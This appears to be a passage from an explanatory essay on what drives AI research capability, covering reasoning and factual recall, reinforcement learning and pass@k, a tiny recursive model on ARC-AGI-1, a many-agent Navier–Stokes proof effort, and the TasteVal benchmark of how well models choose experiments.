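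More of the benefit came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. When Gekhman and colleagues gave the model a short list of these facts and turned reasoning off, it regained most of the improvement. Writing down one fact seems to make another easier to retrieve. But when the model wrote down false facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. When GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300, its rate of false answers on one test rose by over 15 percentage points. Most new false answers were to questions that a model had previously declined to answer. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had received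 an honour "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and settled fairly confidently on the wrong year.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Gekhman and Calderon compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Zhao and colleagues mostly compared some reasoning with more. Zhao and colleagues also note that turning reasoning on can help. A little reasoning seems to recover many stored facts, after which more reasoning mostly produces guesses. Models could probably also get better at using reasoning to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step raised its recall by about one point, and that reinforcement learning can improve recall further.

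Web search largely removes the disadvantage small models have on obscure factual questions because they store less knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of such questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 38% from memory and the smaller GPT-4o mini about 9%. In March 2025 OpenAI reported 90% and 88% for versions that could search. SimpleQA is well suited to search because its questions have short, published answers. Other problems require a model to recall a relevant fact unprompted, and such facts are harder to look up because nothing in the problem indicates what to search for.

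### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

Developers train reasoning models partly by having them attempt problems with checkable answers and making the successful attempts more likely. This raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems it could not solve before or only helps it find the same solutions sooner.

The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems on which at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a problem it solves once in a hundred tries, that chance is 1% at *k* = 1 and 92% at *k* = 256.

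Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model much better at one of them while it stops finding the solution to the other:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | Nearly 100% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were better on one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

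Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. There were 25 school problems that the original model solved in less than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained a valid derivation. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing solutions more likely, and can make it lose some of them.

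On this view, reinforcement learning has much the same effect as more speed. If training raises the chance of success on a problem from 1% to 50%, the model needs two attempts on average instead of a hundred. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that *distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

What counts as a new solution depends on the number of attempts allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would eventually include a correct solution. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a million to one in ten, the model has gained nothing in principle, but someone who makes 256 attempts will see a new ability. The result also doesn't imply that models can find only solutions that people already know, because a new proof could be among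 the outputs that the original model would produce very rarely.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training has trouble with the hardest problems. A common method compares a model's attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that did better than average. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

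Cai and colleagues therefore gave each model worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability before continuing with reinforcement learning, and repeated the process for three rounds. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that the limit can move, but a teacher supplied the first examples of the missing reasoning, so the result is also compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation.

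*Select and Improve* (2026) points to a similar condition. It trained a model to solve short algebra problems, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. The model learnt to handle the longer chains if it had already seen examples with two linked problems, but it did not improve if it had seen only separate problems, even though it had all the individual skills. The paper also cites a study which found that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they already had, and Cai and colleagues mention work in which longer, carefully controlled training widened the range of problems solved. Yue and colleagues' result may therefore describe the open training methods of early 2025 better than reinforcement learning in general.

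### Seven million parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, is perhaps the strongest case for small capacity. It solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The network runs repeatedly on its own internal state before it outputs the whole answer at once.

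The model's original developers reported a score of 45%, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026). Moghe and Chin gave the same kind of puzzle to DeepSeek V3.2, which has nearly 100,000 times as many parameters. It solved 15.5% when it answered immediately and 67% when it could explore possible rules, write programs to test them on the examples and submit two answers. They also cite a 2025 system built on the language model Grok 4 that reached 79.6%, at $8.42 per puzzle.

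Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a public version of the tiny model to find out where its score comes from. They changed one part of the method at a time and tested it on 400 puzzles:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Full method, with a vote over 1,000 versions of each puzzle | 40% |
| One run on the original puzzle, with no vote | 29% |
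| Vote over 1,000 versions, but the answer taken after the first of four rounds | 38% |
| Full method, with a blank or wrong puzzle code | 0% |

The 1,000 versions are the same puzzle with its colours swapped or its grid rotated, reflected or shifted. Running a 7-million-parameter network 1,000 times takes about as much computation as running a 7-billion-parameter network once on an input of the same length. The vote uses this extra computation to partly make up for the network's small size. The runs don't depend on one another, so they add parallel computation. Further rounds on the internal state, which add serial steps, raised the score by only about two points, although they may have mattered more during training.

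The puzzle code is a list of numbers that the network learns for each puzzle. Training included the worked examples of the test puzzles, but not their answers, so the network could learn something about each rule in advance. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the code may work like a key that retrieves a small program for that puzzle. If so, the network partly works out the rule during training, and the time it takes to answer doesn't include that work.

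Even in a single run, the tiny network, with 7 million parameters, solved nearly twice as many puzzles as DeepSeek did when answering immediately. But the tiny network needs to store only what helps with coloured grids, whereas a language model also stores languages, facts and programming. The tiny network also needs a code for each puzzle, and an unfamiliar puzzle has none until further training provides one. Without the right code, the network solved nothing, even with 1,000 runs.

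## AI agents in research: faster, more numerous or better at choosing

The answers from the tiny network's 1,000 runs could only be combined by voting, because no run could use another's results. In September 2026 OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on one mathematical problem and let them exchange messages. An *agent* is a language model that works on a task by itself for a long time, using tools such as a computer for running code. The agents solved the problem in 88 hours.

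### A century of work in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleges in a statement quoted by Scientific American that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI. OpenAI denies having seen any of their work.

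Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous running for one agent. This estimate may be somewhat high, because OpenAI moved some agents from other problems during the run. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each, or 41 per second. They also sent 2.7 million messages, about one per agent every 20 minutes.

Whether one agent could have found the proof in a century depends on what counts as one agent. A computer that can run only one agent at a time could run all 10,000 in turn, saving each one's text while it runs the others and delivering their messages. With the same random choices, it would finish the same proof around 2126. But a single agent with only its own notes would have to keep track of everything the 10,000 agents learned, and might spend decades on an approach that most of them never tried.

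More agents can also make up for a weaker model, but how many are needed depends on whether they can recognise progress. Suppose a proof needs three unusual ideas, and a strong model has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each one per attempt, while a weaker model has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If agents can tell when they have found an idea and pass it on, the weaker model needs 100 times as many attempts as the strong one. If nobody can tell until all three ideas are in place, it needs a million times as many (100 × 100 × 100). If the weaker model can't form one of the ideas at all, adding agents won't help.

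The total of 880,000 hours is compatible with any of these cases. The history of the run doesn't show which one applies either, because OpenAI changed several things along the way. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. This took about 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. During the effort it also switched to a further-trained version of the model and passed the most useful insights from each group of agents to other groups, including the one that found the proof.

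At least some of the work had to happen in order. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the rest, the others had only about 38 hours left to use their solution. Another 10,000 agents couldn't have used it earlier unless they had helped find it sooner.

The closest thing to a comparison between models comes from Understanding AI, which reported that OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried the Millennium problems with its earlier model Astra and failed. The September model was significantly more capable, but it may also have had many more agents. A proper test would give the older model 10,000 agents and the newer model one, on several problems, and let each run until it stopped making progress.

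### One agent and one prompt

The 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 needed far fewer agents per problem. Each solves an open problem or makes substantial progress on one. Almost all came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. That is about as much as one member of the Navier–Stokes team wrote.

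Running many attempts still mattered, but the attempts were spread across different problems. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it got a result on about 9% of them. Attempts at different problems don't depend on one another, so they can all run at once. If the failed attempts were as long as the successful ones, all the attempts together used between 4 and 80 billion tokens, fewer than the work on Navier–Stokes alone.

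The low cost of some results is evidence that the quality of the model mattered. In August, OpenAI released ten results, each on a problem that had seen no progress on its main question for at least a decade. In a passage quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, the company says the tokens needed to find them cost roughly $2,000, apparently for all ten together, though Willison (2026) takes it to mean up to $2,000 each. On either reading, many mathematicians could have afforded to run an older model for as long. If that had been enough, somebody would probably have solved a few of these problems earlier. The argument is weaker because OpenAI, as Willison points out, did not say how many other problems it tried.

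Navier–Stokes was much more expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". At the public prices for GPT-6 Astra that Willison uses, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. The number of agents could therefore well have limited anyone with an equally good model but less money.

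Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. This is some evidence that AI systems don't succeed mainly by trying things quickly. If they did, one might expect most of the results to be counterexamples, because a program can often test many candidates and needs only one to work. But people and programs also find proofs by trial and error, so the evidence is only indirect.

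*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved in November with Anthropic's internal Claude models. But a list of solved problems doesn't show how many agents or attempts each one took.

A model may be good at solving open problems partly because of its long-term store. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique, which replaces a manifold (a generalised surface) with an object from another field, ergodic theory. Two of OpenAI's October solutions use it, on problems that Sauer thinks "could not be farther apart". A solver who had never come across the technique would have had to reinvent it, however fast they thought.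 Even after learning it, they would still have had to see that it applied.

### Bigger brains and longer chains of discovery

It is also hard to tell how much of human intelligence comes from larger brains and how much from better-organised ones. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly under strong selection pressure, so if a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn an early ancestor's brain into a human one, it would probably have happened much sooner.

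Yudkowsky also argues that better algorithms made larger brains more worthwhile. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking brought little advantage, brains would evolve to be smaller. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra brain tissue must have become more valuable as the algorithms improved.

This argument doesn't establish how much extra size would match a given improvement in algorithms. Brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition could affect both. Yudkowsky adds that John von Neumann did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size. But if better algorithms and larger size multiply each other's effects, there may be no correct way to determine how much each contributed. The same could be true of OpenAI's better model and its 10,000 agents.

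Yudkowsky treats speed separately, as the number of steps that can be carried out in sequence in a given time. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. If people had made one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years, they would have made about 10^12 remarks in sequence. A computer chip from 2013 could carry out a hundred times as many sequential steps in a day, although each step is far simpler than a remark.

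Yudkowsky argues that extra workers can't replace serial time, citing as evidence that the chipmaker Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research and hadn't doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast. This is weak evidence because Intel might not have found enough good researchers, or might have expected the extra ones to cost more than they brought in. Yudkowsky also mentions Carl Shulman's suggestion that Intel was waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

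### When experiments set the pace

Outside mathematics, a faster thinker may have to wait for experiments and run short of information, like Hutter's sped-up agent. Yudkowsky gives the example of particle physics, where progress depends on accelerators that take years to build.

Yudkowsky replies that laboratories have had little reason to build faster instruments while human thought was the slower part, and would invest in them if that changed. He accepts that building instruments would still take longer than rewriting a program. He also points out that a fast thinker could get more out of the great deal of data that already exists, for example by working out the shapes of proteins. DeepMind's program AlphaFold has since done this for a great many proteins. But it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, which shows that a fast thinker can still depend heavily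 on slow experiments.

A hypothetical project with 30 rounds shows how speed, numbers and good choices interact. In each round, a researcher thinks for two days, then runs three one-day experiments on a single machine, and needs all three results to plan the next round.

| Change | Days per round | Rounds | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 3 | 30 | 150 |
| Thinking 100 times as fast | 0.02 + 3 | 30 | 91 |
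| Three machines | 2 + 1 | 30 | 90 |
| Choices good enough to halve the rounds | 2 + 3 | 15 | 75 |
| Fast thinking and three machines | 0.02 + 1 | 30 | 31 |
| All three changes | 0.02 + 1 | 15 | 15 |

Once the researcher thinks fast and has three machines, even infinitely fast thinking would save less than a further day. A fourth machine would save nothing unless the researcher had another useful experiment to run on it. To save more time, the researcher would have to shorten the experiments or need fewer rounds of them. *TastyBench* (2025), by Parv Mahajan and colleagues, quotes a similar claim from the forecast *AI 2027*, that limited hardware and delays would make AI research "hit sharply diminishing returns" without better choices of experiment.

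### Measuring the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research and keep them secret so that no model can train on them. They published one other problem, which is not part of the test. In it, a researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and has to pick 500 million to train a small language model to predict good text in all nine. Only 12 million tokens are in Zulu, so the researcher might test whether repeating the Zulu pages helps more than adding new German ones.

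The model under test describes each experiment in words but can't write or run the code itself. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, does that and reports back. Each attempt can last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip, running one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

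Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, so it needs about 17 hours of experiments to get as far as they do in 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results vary so much between problems. OpenAI's older model o1 scored 0.07, so the experts could match its 40-hour result in under three hours.

Because everyone has the same chip and the same coding agent, Opus 5.5 can't have won by programming faster or running more experiments at once. But some of its advantage may come from thinking speed, which lets it think more about each experiment. Thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours, and a model can write far more than a person within the 120 hours.

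Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with an earlier model, Opus 5.0. While an experiment ran, they did not let the model sit idle until it had written 200,000 tokens. It then often made numerical predictions, decided in advance when to abandon an experiment, and searched the literature more widely. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, with an interval from a 14% fall to a 118% rise, and total cost rose by 53%. More thinking may replace some experiments, but this test is too small to show reliably at what rate.

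A researcher who can predict an experiment's result by thinking doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' errors were about halfway between the errors from always guessing the previous score and the smallest errors that random variation allows.

The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 15 months since 2023. When progress on a problem slows towards the end, a slightly better result can correspond to a large saving of time, so a model that reaches the experts' result in half the time won't necessarily get much further in the remaining half.

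### What the test leaves out

The test gives little evidence about whether AI agents can come up with new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the published literature. Most were tuned or combined versions of known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to develop a new method. The best experts were better at judging whether an improvement was real. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored gains smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

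Jaffe and Sherburn also gave the researchers their problems and, in the main test, a clear score to aim for. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though this could be chance with so few problems. Choosing a good problem is harder to measure. Anthropic built a separate test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's preferred answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

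### One fast researcher against many slow ones

Jaffe and Sherburn stress that serial and parallel computing are not interchangeable. A longer run gives a researcher more chances to learn from earlier results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. Their figure of 2.3 therefore means that Opus 5.5 needs less than half the time on the same chip, but it doesn't show that Opus 5.5 could do the work in the same time with half as many chips.

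Jaffe and Sherburn also describe Tom Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 model of when AI could speed up its own improvement without outside help. In that model, better AI helps only by getting more research out of each unit of computing spent on thinking, and the estimated effect is too small for progress to sustain itself. Jaffe and Sherburn add the choice of experiments as a separate input. Progress then sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, but only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The calculation assumes that the trend on eight small problems also holds in laboratories that run many large experiments at once, which nobody has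 tested.

Economists often assume that twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because some duplicate each other's work or have to wait for it. If *N* researchers each work at speed *s*, their progress per hour might be *s* × *N*^*λ*, where *λ* is between 0 and 1. Doubling the speed then doubles progress, as long as the researchers don't have to wait for experiments. With *λ* = 0.5, doubling progress without raising the speed takes four times as many researchers.

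For the Navier–Stokes run, *λ* = 1 would mean that the agents did as much work as one agent would do in a century. With *λ* = 0.5, the 10,000 agents would have done the work of only 100, which one agent could have done in 8,800 hours, or about a year. OpenAI could estimate *λ* by giving the same set of problems to 1, 100 and 10,000 agents running the same model, and timing each group.
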